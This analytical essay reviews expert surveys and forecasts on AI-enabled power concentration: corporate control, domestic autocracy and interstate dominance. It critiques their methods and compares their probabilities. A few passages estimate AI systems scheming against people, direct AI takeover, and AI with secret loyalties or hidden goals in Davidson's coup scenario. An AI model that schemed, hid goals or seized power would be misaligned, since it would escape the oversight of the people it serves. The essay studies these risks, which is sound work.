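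The order of the questions also matters. Someone who has just given interstate dominance a 10% probability may stay close to 10% for domestic autocracy. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, modelled how experts' earlier answers influence later ones in online surveys. They found that such anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and recommend correcting for it statistically. Randomising the order would at least prevent the same outcome from always coming first.

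Changing the answer format can help less than it might seem to. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that letting people answer with a lower and an upper probability does not remove partition dependence. Tversky and Koehler found that asking for frequencies, such as the number of deaths out of every hundred, makes totals less inflated, but Chandrashekar and colleagues found that it did not eliminate the conjunction fallacy.

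Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) report in *Debiasing System 1* that short lessons on the logic of such problems can improve people's answers. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, but they did not test whether this reduces the error. A survey on power concentration could follow this advice by describing a dominant country, an autocrat and a controlling company at similar length, and by giving as much detail about futures in which none of them takes power.

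## Expert surveys that ask about concentration

Two large surveys have asked experts about AI and concentration since 2025. In one, specialists in AI risk judged how much harm concentrated power might cause. In the other, foreign policy experts predicted how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI. Neither survey estimated interstate dominance, domestic autocracy and corporate control separately, but some of the questions and written comments are more relevant to one outcome than to the others.

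### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran the Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They could revise their answers in the second and third rounds, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

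The 24 risks come from a taxonomy that *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) derived from 43 existing classifications. The database has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The taxonomy's category "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" covers "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, and the resulting unfair sharing of benefits and increased inequality.

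The "entities or groups" could be countries, ruling parties or companies. The description also treats inequality as the result, which makes some cases hard to classify, such as a general who uses AI to seize power but leaves everyone's income unchanged.

The database gives the same category label to entries about different kinds of power concentration. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the entries, lists one about people using generative AI to strengthen authoritative power, which is closest to domestic autocracy. Another, *Unequal distribution of harms and benefits*, is about AI industries that tend towards monopoly, which is closest to corporate control.

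Some evidence about domestic autocracy is outside the power centralization category. Slattery and colleagues filed each risk under the category that fitted it best, even where categories overlapped. The taxonomy puts surveillance, censorship and propaganda aimed at political processes under disinformation, and races between AI developers or states under competitive dynamics. The power centralization category therefore leaves out some of what the experts thought about rulers using AI against their opponents.

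### Deaths, money and dictatorship on one scale

The experts estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over the next five years, according to a dashboard by MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did not estimate how likely power was to become concentrated, so an expert who was certain that it would could still give catastrophe a very low probability if they expected the damage by 2030 to be small.

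The team defined each level for ten kinds of harm. The table gives the top three levels for three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and weakened democratic institutions |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
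| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, respondents were told to use the highest level that any of them reached. A financial loss of $100 billion, or about $12 per person worldwide, was therefore enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died and every democracy survived. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

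The scale is easier to apply to some outcomes than to others. A president who stays in office after losing a court case has carried out an authoritarian takeover, which counts as severe. But the outcome might count as catastrophic if "lock-in" can happen in a single country, or if the regime becomes a "total surveillance state", one of the catastrophic examples under privacy.

The ten kinds of harm do not include a country's loss of independence. If a dominant country ordered all the others to close their large data centres, an expert could call this catastrophic only because the closures would probably cost more than $100 billion. If its orders cost little to follow, its power over the rest of the world might rate very low on the scale.

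Corporate control has a similar problem. A company that could stop a parliament from voting on a price cap would be undermining a democratic institution, which rates as "substantial". An expert would choose a higher level only if they imagined a further consequence, such as large financial losses or the end of democracy.

### The ratings with and without mitigation

Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and 80 people rated power centralization. Assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, they gave it an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, between substantial and severe. This was the fourth highest of the 24 risks, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the order of these four means little.

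The 80 experts gave a catastrophe from power centralization an average probability of 18.0%, with a 95% interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. The interval reflects how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts, but not the chance that such experts are wrong as a group. Experiments on partition dependence suggest that people lean towards dividing points equally among the options they are given, which here would have given each of the five levels 20%.

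The team also asked about a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the average probability of a catastrophe from power centralization fell to 11%. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk in the study, which puts power centralization between 2.94 and 3.11, close to substantial.

Mitigation cut the probability of a catastrophe from power centralization by about two-fifths, a smaller reduction than for some other risks. For competitive dynamics, the probability fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. In their comments, the experts attributed the persistence of risks like power centralization to economies of scale in computing, self-reinforcing advantages, and the way commercial and political power strengthen each other. Better safeguards inside an AI model would do little about any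 of these.

The team described mitigation only briefly and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies. Some may have pictured strict antitrust enforcement, which would mainly limit companies, while others may have pictured a government takeover of AI development, which could make autocracy more likely. The fall from 18% to 11% may therefore combine answers about different policies.

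Experts may also have pictured different routes to the same level of harm, as Saeri and colleagues point out in a footnote. An expert might focus on financial loss, for example, because it is easier to quantify. Suppose 27 of the 80 experts thought mainly of losses above $100 billion and gave a catastrophe a 40% chance, while the other 53 thought mainly of authoritarian lock-in and gave it 7%. The average would be 18%, the same as if all 80 had thought of lock-in and given it an 18% chance. The second case would be far more alarming for democracy.

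In another question, all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%. So the concern extends beyond the people who specialise in it, though this question used the same broad category.

### The experts' reasons

The written comments give some idea of what respondents had in mind. The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has five comments on power centralization, and the main paper quotes a sixth. One of the five describes two scenarios, so the table has seven rows.

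| Reason given | Nearest outcome | What it would still take |
|---|---|---|
| People hand their decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, whose owners gain influence | Corporate control | Governments become unable to regulate or replace the companies |
| The three largest AI companies sell data to a government, which uses it for surveillance | Domestic autocracy | Rulers become able to ignore elections and courts |
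| AI resources gather in the global north, and the global south falls further behind | Interstate dominance | One country or a united bloc becomes able to impose its will on the others |
| The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of its value | None | The companies gain power over governments as well as a larger share of the market |
| Established AI companies use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new ones | None | The survivors become suppliers that governments cannot do without |
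| AI companies become so rich that they buy up property and mines, and living costs rise | None | The owners use their assets to control governments |
| The organisations that develop AI capture its benefits, and their advantage reinforces itself | Unclear | The developer turns its advantage into power, for itself or for a state that controls it |

None of these comments fully describes any of the three outcomes. Companies appear in most of them, usually as businesses that become rich or drive out competitors. Nobody in this group mentions a coup, a leader who refuses to leave office, or a country that can disarm its rivals.

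The five excerpts can't show how common each view was among the 80 experts, because the team chose them partly for their different reasoning. They therefore don't establish that the experts were thinking mainly about companies. If 40 experts had written about dictators and one about house prices, the team might still have included one excerpt on each.

The comments also have different purposes. Only the ones about the stock market and squeezing out new companies explain a severity rating. The comment on the global south explains why people there are vulnerable, and the one on property explains which industries are exposed. The comment with two scenarios explains why its writer chose power centralization as one of their top concerns.

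Both published reasons for severity ratings are about markets. The expert who worried about new AI companies thought that failures and forced sales could destroy between $100 million and $10 billion, and so called the harm severe, the same level as an authoritarian takeover. This expert also doubted that mitigation would help much, because it would target safety rather than competition and because antitrust cases move slowly.

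The expert who cited the S&P 500 wrote that the share of the ten largest companies had roughly quadrupled in five years. That would put it below 10% in 2020, when it was already around a quarter. The share has grown, but much more slowly than this expert thought, and the expert conceded that the growth might be a bubble. Even a much larger share would be weak evidence of corporate control.

Experts did write about authoritarian rule, but to explain their ratings of risks other than power centralization. One, commenting on disinformation and surveillance, described American civil servants coming under political pressure and surveillance from their own government. Another argued that false information was keeping fascist governments in power and that those governments had no incentive to stop it. Both comments are closer to domestic autocracy than anything in the excerpts on power centralization.

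### Whether the data allow a breakdown

The public charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* break down the severity ratings by risk and by level of harm, with and without mitigation. MIT also charts how much responsibility the experts assigned to each group, including developers, users and governments. The experts also rated how vulnerable each group is. None of these results shows who would gain the power.

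The vulnerability ratings come closest to distinguishing corporate control from domestic autocracy. The experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization, but this fits both a company exploiting its customers and a state watching its citizens. A high rating for governments doesn't necessarily indicate corporate control either, because the study puts governments, regulators and standards bodies in one group. A president who seized power would belong to the same group as the regulators who lost it.

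For most of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. These may be the right parties to manage a risk such as fraud, but for power concentration they include the company that might escape regulation and the executive branch that might abuse its oversight powers.

Each expert gave only one set of severity ratings for the whole category in each scenario, so the ratings alone can't yield separate estimates for each outcome. A researcher who could match written comments to ratings might group the experts by the outcome they seemed to have in mind and compare the groups' ratings. That would still leave out experts who wrote no comments, and an expert who wrote about monopolies may have been thinking about dictators too.

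The panel's makeup limits what can be concluded from the 18% figure. About 79% of the experts whose region is known were from Europe or North America, and only two were from Africa, so the people most exposed to the divide between north and south had little influence on the average. The experts also rated risks in their own specialities, which may especially worry them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also report sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks such as power centralization that have no historical base rate.

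### How many actors will build frontier AI

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. The main question was about who would be able to build frontier AI, which is a risk factor for the three outcomes rather than a harm they might cause.

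Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, answered on a slider that ran from "2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems" to dozens of actors, each able to develop frontier AI independently. CFR did not tell respondents whether an actor was a country or a company.

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 46% of respondents expected capabilities to stay concentrated and 54% expected them to spread. The answers formed two groups towards opposite ends of the 100-point scale, with only 10% between 40 and 60, so an average would not represent most respondents' views.

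These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every expert thought concentration was slightly more likely than not and put the slider on that side, 100% would "expect" concentration, even though none of them would be confident. CFR also asked respondents how confident they were in their estimates, and Brandt and Segal describe a high degree of humility about predictions ten years ahead.

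Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, offer two explanations for the split. One is that experts disagree about whether scaling laws will hold. These laws describe how AI has been observed to improve as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. If the patterns continue, Brandt and Segal explain, frontier AI would remain expensive and few could afford to build it. Other experts expect new methods or chips to make it smaller and cheaper.

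The other explanation is that respondents had different ideas of what it means for frontier AI to spread. Suppose two experts both expect that in 2035 only twelve American and twelve Chinese companies will be able to build frontier AI. An expert who counts countries sees two actors and puts the slider at the concentrated end, while one who counts companies sees 24 and puts it near the opposite end, even though both made the same prediction.

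Other parts of the survey may have encouraged either reading. Soon after the slider, respondents ranked four possible futures by stability. Three of the futures' names, "contested hegemony", "regulated bipolarity" and "fragmented multipolarity", suggest relations between countries. But when Brandt and Segal describe the results, they call the dozens of actors "states and nonstate actors".

CFR could test the second explanation with answers it already has. In a later question, respondents chose the most likely AI landscape in 2035, and two of the options described a duopoly of the United States and China. Anyone who chose a duopoly after predicting dozens of actors on the slider was probably counting companies. If very few people gave both answers, disagreement about technology would be the better explanation.

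Older respondents were also less likely to predict concentration. The share who did was 61% among those aged 35 to 49, 53% among those aged 50 to 64, and 32% among those aged 65 or over. The combined figure for ages 35 to 64 works out at 57%, so the overall majority for wider access depends on the oldest group. Older respondents might be more sceptical about scaling, or they might more often have counted companies, but the published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

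CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and does not present the results as representative. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65. While 73% considered themselves familiar with international relations, only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI. The sample is better suited to questions about how governments would respond to an American lead than to whether scaling will continue.

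### When fewer developers means less danger

CFR also asked what would change the respondents' predictions. More than 60% said that nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate frontier capabilities. They may be right, but nationalisation would usually make corporate control less likely.

Forty-three percent of respondents said that a binding international treaty would also concentrate capabilities. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of nuclear arms control, which limits how many countries have the weapons. A treaty of this kind could leave fewer actors with AI while restricting what they do with it. If inspectors could enforce the restrictions, the chance of interstate dominance might fall.

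Wider access to AI doesn't rule out these forms of power concentration either. Dozens of independent and equally capable countries would make interstate dominance hard, but each could still be an autocracy. Having dozens of AI companies in one country would protect other countries much less from dominance if that country's government restricted foreign sales.

### CFR's separate questions

Later sections of the survey distinguished countries from companies more clearly. In the question about the AI landscape, respondents chose among five options: a duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several countries close behind, at least five actors near the frontier, American dominance, and Chinese dominance. CFR's written accounts of the results give no percentages for these options.

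Even a large vote for American dominance would have been only indirect evidence that respondents expected interstate dominance, because the questionnaire defined that option as China falling significantly behind in AI. China could be years behind and still refuse American demands if its nuclear deterrent worked. Votes for the duopoly options are better evidence that respondents do not expect interstate dominance, since neither country could easily dominate the world if the other kept up.

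The results on companies are clearer. Brandt and Segal report that 75% of respondents expected AI to give non-state actors more leverage relative to states. The questionnaire defined leverage as independent economic, political or military power, and counted companies, armed groups, criminal networks and charities as non-state actors. When asked which type of non-state actor would gain the most, nearly 70% chose frontier AI labs and large technology firms.

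The two figures overlap only partly, because someone could expect states to keep the upper hand and still think that companies would gain more than criminals. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 45% must have expected both that non-state actors would gain on states and that AI companies would gain the most. That expectation about the direction of change is widely shared, but it doesn't amount to a 45% chance of corporate control, since a company can gain leverage over a government that still taxes and regulates it.

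In a question about the economy, CFR gave respondents separate options for productivity gains going mainly to "a small number of private actors" and going mainly to advanced economies, but Brandt and Segal's summary pools them again into a single 68%. In their longer account, they write that a little over half of respondents expected the gains to go to a few people in the most developed economies. If that refers only to the option about advanced economies, about one respondent in six chose private actors, and the 68% mostly reflects expected differences between countries.

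The survey's closest question to domestic autocracy was about institutions that fail to keep up with AI. Only 5% of respondents expected domestic institutions to keep pace. CFR then asked where this gap was most likely to cause social or political instability. The options included democratic backsliding through AI surveillance or disinformation, regulatory capture by AI companies, courts that can't deal with harms from AI, and disruption to jobs. Brandt and Segal list job losses, backsliding and regulatory capture as top concerns, but they don't give a percentage for each in the text.

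Unlike the Delphi category, this question distinguishes between threats from rulers and threats from companies. But respondents could choose only one answer, so anyone who thought both were very likely had to leave one out. The question was also about instability, and a successful autocracy might be extremely stable. An expert who expected AI surveillance to end protests and keep a ruler secure for decades could reasonably have chosen job losses instead.

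## Forecasting questions and personal estimates

Forecasting questions usually describe events more precisely than survey categories do, because someone eventually has to decide whether the event happened. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has asked its users about events similar to corporate control and domestic autocracy, and it publishes a combined forecast for each question, usually the median. A few individuals have also published their own probabilities. Many of the figures are between 3% and 25%, but they cover different places and periods. One figure looks like a probability but is an estimate of something else.

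### AI companies five years after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Unless otherwise specified, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction.

Two of the questions are relevant to corporate control. One is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). Its median forecast was 7% in October 2024, 3% in July 2025 and 6% in November 2025, when about 70 people had taken part. These changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In July 2025 the middle half of their predictions ran from 1% to 14%.

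The choice of average also affects the estimate. In October 2024, when 32 people had answered, Metaculus showed a mean of 14.1%, twice the median, because some forecasters gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

The other question is will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). In January 2025, Metaculus users gave this a 10% chance, and the middle half of predictions ran from 5% to 26%. By November 2025 the forecast had fallen to 6%, with 59 forecasters.

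A company with its own military power would come close to corporate control, since states normally reserve that power for themselves. Economic dominance is weaker evidence of corporate control, because a dominant company might still pay its taxes and obey the courts. Corporate control could also happen without either, because a government can depend on a supplier whose revenue is tiny relative to world output.

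The two questions have the same condition and date, so their estimates imply that the probability of at least one of the events happening is between 6% and 12%. It is probably well below 12%, because a company that dominated the world economy could afford an army, which makes the two events more likely to happen together.

Both questions are about a single moment. Suppose a company dominates the economy two years after AGI and the government nationalises it two years later. The answer at the five-year mark would be no, although the company had enormous power for a time.

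That moment also has no fixed date. The scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2036 is late enough only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. In October 2026, Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, but they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. A probability for a calendar year therefore also requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If AGI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, the 6% for a company with military power would contribute 4.8 percentage points to a forecast for 2045. Assuming that humanity survives makes much less difference, since forecasters gave only a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI.

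### How much democracy there will be

Another question in the series, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024), had a median estimate of 13% from 36 forecasters in November 2025. This is an estimate of how much democracy there will be, not of the probability that democracy survives.

The title gives no unit, but the figure closely matches the share of people who live in liberal democracies, which hold elections, protect individual rights and limit the government's power. On a separate Metaculus question, users estimated that 1.09 billion people, about 13% of the world's population, would live in liberal democracies in 2025. If this is the right unit, forecasters expected the share five years after AGI to be about the same as it is now.

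They were not confident about this. They put a quarter of the probability below about 8% and another quarter above about 25%, so their estimate includes both a large decline and a near doubling.

The estimate is much higher under a broader definition of democracy. In October 2025, it was 52.5% for Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy in 2040?* (2021), from 29 forecasters. The gap between this and the 13% is probably due to the many countries that hold competitive elections but do not qualify as liberal democracies, rather than to AGI destroying most of the world's democracies.

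The share of the world's population living in autocracies is also a crude measure of domestic autocracy. India has about 17% of the world's population, so reclassifying it would change the share more than if a dozen small democracies became autocracies.

### American democracy before 2030

*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists forecasts as they stood on 8 October 2025. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3% chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028.

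If the same people held both beliefs consistently, at least 22 of the 25 percentage points came from futures in which Trump leaves office on time. In those futures, a successor could still rule as an autocrat, or the country could fall below some standard of democracy while voters could still remove the government. The second outcome would not count as domestic autocracy in the sense of unchecked rule.

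Results from Manifold, where people bet with play money, also depended heavily on wording. Its users gave a 61% chance that V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, would still rate the United States a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, implying a 39% chance that it would not. They gave a 48% chance that Trump's second term would be "the end of Democracy as we know it", a phrase that different people could apply to very different events.

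Users of the two platforms also disagreed about civil war. Manifold users gave it a 13% chance before 2030, and Metaculus users gave it 4% before 2031. The same event is at least as likely over a longer period, so the two groups must have differed in their definitions or their judgement.

A former top trader on Manifold commented that the forecasts in the post were misleading, partly because of the cost of tying up money for years. Suppose a market prices an event at 5% and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. The trader can pay 95 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if the event doesn't happen, but would earn at most about 1.3% a year over four years. A savings account might pay more, so the price may stay too high. This objection does not apply to Metaculus, whose users don't stake money on their forecasts.

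The trader proposed more concrete questions, such as whether Trump would be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, and expected a probability below 5%. Another commenter quoted a leading forecaster who would not put the probability of an authoritarian takeover above 5% without seeing, for example, open defiance of the Supreme Court. Such tests are easier to judge, but they could miss a gradual erosion of democracy in which the government never openly defies a court because it has already chosen the judges.

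Metaculus also has a US Democracy Index, which combines 39 indicators in areas such as electoral integrity and civil liberties. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* discusses how the choice of questions can introduce bias. For instance, if one party is more likely to cancel elections and the other to censor speech, the weight given to each threat affects which party looks more dangerous.

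None of these forecasts depends on AI. They estimate the conditions in which the American government might adopt powerful AI, and some of the futures they cover involve no AI-enabled coup.

### Government control of an AI company

A government takeover of an AI company can make corporate control less likely and domestic autocracy more likely. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers takeovers of AI companies and projects before 2029. The forecast was 20% in October 2025, from 82 forecasters, and was still 20% in November.

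Kalshi, a prediction market that uses real money, had a similar question with a deadline one year later. According to Octagon AI, which analyses such markets, the question resolves to yes if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 1 January 2030. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43% two days later. Octagon AI found no event to explain the recovery.

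The extra year can explain some of the gap between Kalshi's price and the Metaculus forecast. The forecasts were also made about half a year apart, and the two platforms may differ on what counts as control. For example, a government could hold shares in a company without running it.

A government can also lead AI development without taking over a company. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports forecasters' and subject-matter experts' estimates of the chance that a US government-led project will build and acquire a level of advanced AI that the institute calls AIR-10. The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%.

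Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), a nationalised company (4%) and legal compulsion (3%). Only the last two, 7% in total, involve the state taking over a company or forcing it to cooperate. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if it succeeded. Such control would matter a great deal for domestic autocracy, but the headline figures of 28% and 40% don't reflect it.

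In October 2026, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that the group developing the first AGI would be part of a government project and an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit company. Yet their median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes was February 2028, more than two years before their median date for general AI. They seem to have expected that such a project would probably start before AGI was developed, but that a company would still develop it first.

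### Davidson's 10%

In two 2025 interviews, Tom Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%. In the Future of Life Institute interview, released on 17 July, the estimate covered the next 30 years. In the AXRP interview in August, he gave no time frame. Because both estimates come from the same person, the second adds little evidence to the first.

Davidson told AXRP that some of the conditions for a coup were fairly likely. He expects very few companies to develop superintelligent AI, and he sees few effective checks on their chief executives. He also expects those executives to use AI to increase their own influence. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk likes.

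Most of the uncertainty is in two steps, an executive being willing to do something egregious and the plan succeeding, to which he gave about 40% each. New safeguards could rule out the first. The plan can succeed only if the secret loyalty spreads to military systems and the executive is confident that the AI has no hidden goals of its own.

These steps describe a coup by a company leader, so the 16% obtained by multiplying their probabilities excludes a coup by a president. The estimate depends heavily on which routes a forecaster counts. If a coup by a president were equally likely and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 29%, nearly three times the 10% Davidson started with.

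Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia were at "very large risk" of an executive coup in the long run, but gave no number. He said a coup in China might just cement the existing system. A worldwide estimate that counted such cases could be far above 10%.

Davidson put the chance of a coup from existing political trends alone at about 2%, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Metaculus users gave a far higher chance, 25%, that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, even though Davidson's estimate covers a much longer period. A coup is a narrower event than ceasing to be a democracy, which could explain some of the difference, but Davidson may also have been more optimistic about American institutions than those forecasters.

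He said the estimate should change depending on whether Congress, the courts or the public could see how companies and the executive branch were using AI to design weapons. It should also change with standard measures of fair elections, press freedom, surveillance and censorship. His 10% assumes that many of these conditions will probably get worse while AI improves quickly, so a law that gave legislators access to records of military AI research would be a reason to lower it.

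### Caplan's 5% over a thousand years

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge during the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. This much more extreme event combines domestic autocracy with a global version of interstate dominance, and also requires entrenchment.

The estimate was not about AI. The chapter appeared in a book that covered AI among many other dangers. In a 2008 Econlib post about the book, Caplan wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear that any of the other dangers threatened his life more than air travel did.

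Caplan was particularly concerned that people might create a world government to protect themselves from other catastrophes, and that it would then become totalitarian. The probability of lasting totalitarianism therefore depends on how likely a world government is to form. If that likelihood were 20%, for example, an overall figure of 5% would imply a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism once there was a world government. Doubling the chance of a world government to 40% would then double the overall figure to 10%.

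Someone who accepted Forethought's argument that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government might make such a change. But they would also have to reconsider the 25%, because a world government made up of many democracies might be less likely to become totalitarian than one run by a company's chief executive.

The thousand-year requirement excludes most of what people would call a disaster. A world dictatorship that collapsed after 300 years would not count. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted long, and asked whether this was inherent or accidental. The more a forecaster attributes their short lives to accident, the higher the probability they should give to a lasting one.

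A 5% risk spread evenly over a thousand years comes to about 0.15% in any 30-year period. Even if Caplan was right about the total, the risk would not be spread evenly if it depended on a technology that arrived this century.

### Two broader estimates

The highest numbers come from people who combined several outcomes. In an online discussion of how humanity might gradually lose control to AI, one participant gave "40%-ish" to a loose group of outcomes: gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. They also gave 20% to AI systems scheming against people, and perhaps 10% to a direct takeover after efforts to prevent it.

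The 40% estimate has no deadline. Most of it could come from human dictators or from gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems may end up with the power.

Another participant thought concentrated power would be close to certain if China won the AI race, and less likely if the United States did. Suppose China has a 30% chance of winning and the United States has a 70% chance, and that the probability of concentration is 100% if China wins and 15% if the United States wins. The overall probability of concentration is then about 40%, and about three-quarters of that comes from China winning. Someone who accepted the same conditional probabilities but gave China almost no chance of winning would estimate about 15% overall.

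A simulation from 2026 produced a bleaker forecast. Its creator submitted it to a forum, which rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text. In the model, AI companies gain power as they extend their technical lead and replace workers. Rising unemployment makes the public aware of the problem after about a year and a half, and legislation follows about two and a half years later. Meanwhile, the companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens the laws that pass.

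Under the model's central assumptions, the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027. The companies reach a 60% share of power around 2031 if AI replaces workers as quickly as the creator expects, and around 2041 on the slowest schedule. The creator chose the 60% threshold rather than deriving it. The model also assumes smooth growth, treats the leading companies as nearly a single bloc, and leaves out limits on energy supply, each of which makes concentration easier.

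The creator separately gave a 55–65% chance of "stable autocracy" or its equivalent within 20 years, defined as at most ten entities controlling more than 60% of the world's economic power in a way that ordinary democratic processes can't reverse. Despite the name, the definition seems closest to corporate control. If countries count as entities, the ten largest economies already produce about two-thirds of world output, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether democratic processes could reverse that concentration.

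The creator also listed four sources of uncertainty, including rival autocracies and successful early reform, with probabilities that add up to 50%. If these were alternatives to stable autocracy, the total would be at least 105%. They may overlap, but the post doesn't say by how much. The simulation shows how slow legislation and lobbying could reinforce each other, but it gives little reason to prefer 60% to 20%.

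### The figures side by side

In this table, "AGI" in the condition column means that AGI has arrived without causing human extinction.

| Nearest outcome | Event | Place | Condition | Deadline | Number | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | One AI company dominates the economy | World | AGI | Five years after AGI | 6% | November 2025 |
| Corporate control | An AI company is a military power | World | AGI | Five years after AGI | 6% | November 2025 |
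| Domestic autocracy | Amount of democracy | World | AGI | Five years after AGI | 13%, not a probability | November 2025 |
| Domestic autocracy | Country is not a democracy | United States | None | 2030 | 25% | October 2025 |
| Domestic autocracy | AI-enabled coup | United States | None | 30 years | 10% | July 2025 |
| Domestic autocracy | AI-enabled coup | United States | None | None given | 10% | August 2025 |
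| Domestic autocracy | Coup from existing political trends | United States | Ignores AI | 30 years | 2% | July 2025 |
| Dominance and autocracy together | World totalitarian government lasting 1,000 years | World | None | 1,000 years | 5% | 2008 |
| Several, pooled | Gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration and loss of democracy | Not specified | None | None given | 40% | 2025 or later |
| Several, pooled | Ten or fewer entities irreversibly control 60% of economic power | World | None | 20 years | 55–65% | 2026 |
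| Risk factor | Government takes control of an AI company | United States | None | Before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 |
| Risk factor | Government takes operational control of an AI company | United States | None | Before 2030 | 34–43% | April 2026 |
| Risk factor | A government project develops the first AGI | World | AGI is developed | None given | 11% | October 2026 |

Few of these numbers can be compared directly. The two questions about companies can be, because they share a condition and a date. Davidson's 10% and 2% also cover the same country and period, so they suggest he thinks AI makes an American coup about five times as likely. The two forecasts of a government takeover can be compared roughly, after allowing for the later deadline and the different dates.

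Adding the figures for domestic autocracy together would count some outcomes twice. For example, an AI-enabled coup in 2029 would count towards both the 25% and Davidson's 10%. The pooled estimates already include forms of autocracy and corporate control, so adding a separate estimate of either to them would cause the same problem.

Estimating the probability of an outcome from the probability of a risk factor requires conditional probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 20% chance of taking control of an AI company. If domestic autocracy has a 15% chance after a takeover and an 8% chance without one, its overall chance is 9.4%. The 20% forecast is only one of the three numbers in this calculation, and no one has published good estimates of the other two.

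### The missing forecast for interstate dominance

The table has no estimate of the chance that one country will be able to impose its will on the others. Caplan's 5% is the closest, but it excludes dominance by a democracy or by any country that leaves foreign governments in place. Davidson considers complete American dominance unlikely without a coup, but gives no number.

Other Metaculus questions cover conditions that could favour dominance. In November 2025, users put the chance of a third world war by five years after AGI at 8%. Such a war could produce a dominant country, but it could also leave every major power weaker. In October 2026, Metaculus users expected world output to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with half the probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. That is fast by today's standards, but the world economy could grow that quickly with or without one country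 outgrowing the rest.

Interstate dominance is hard to turn into a forecasting question because it concerns what a country could do. A country might be able to disarm all its rivals but never try, and the governments that knew this would have reasons to keep it secret. The people resolving the question might never learn that a missile shield worked, whereas they could easily establish that a company owned an army.

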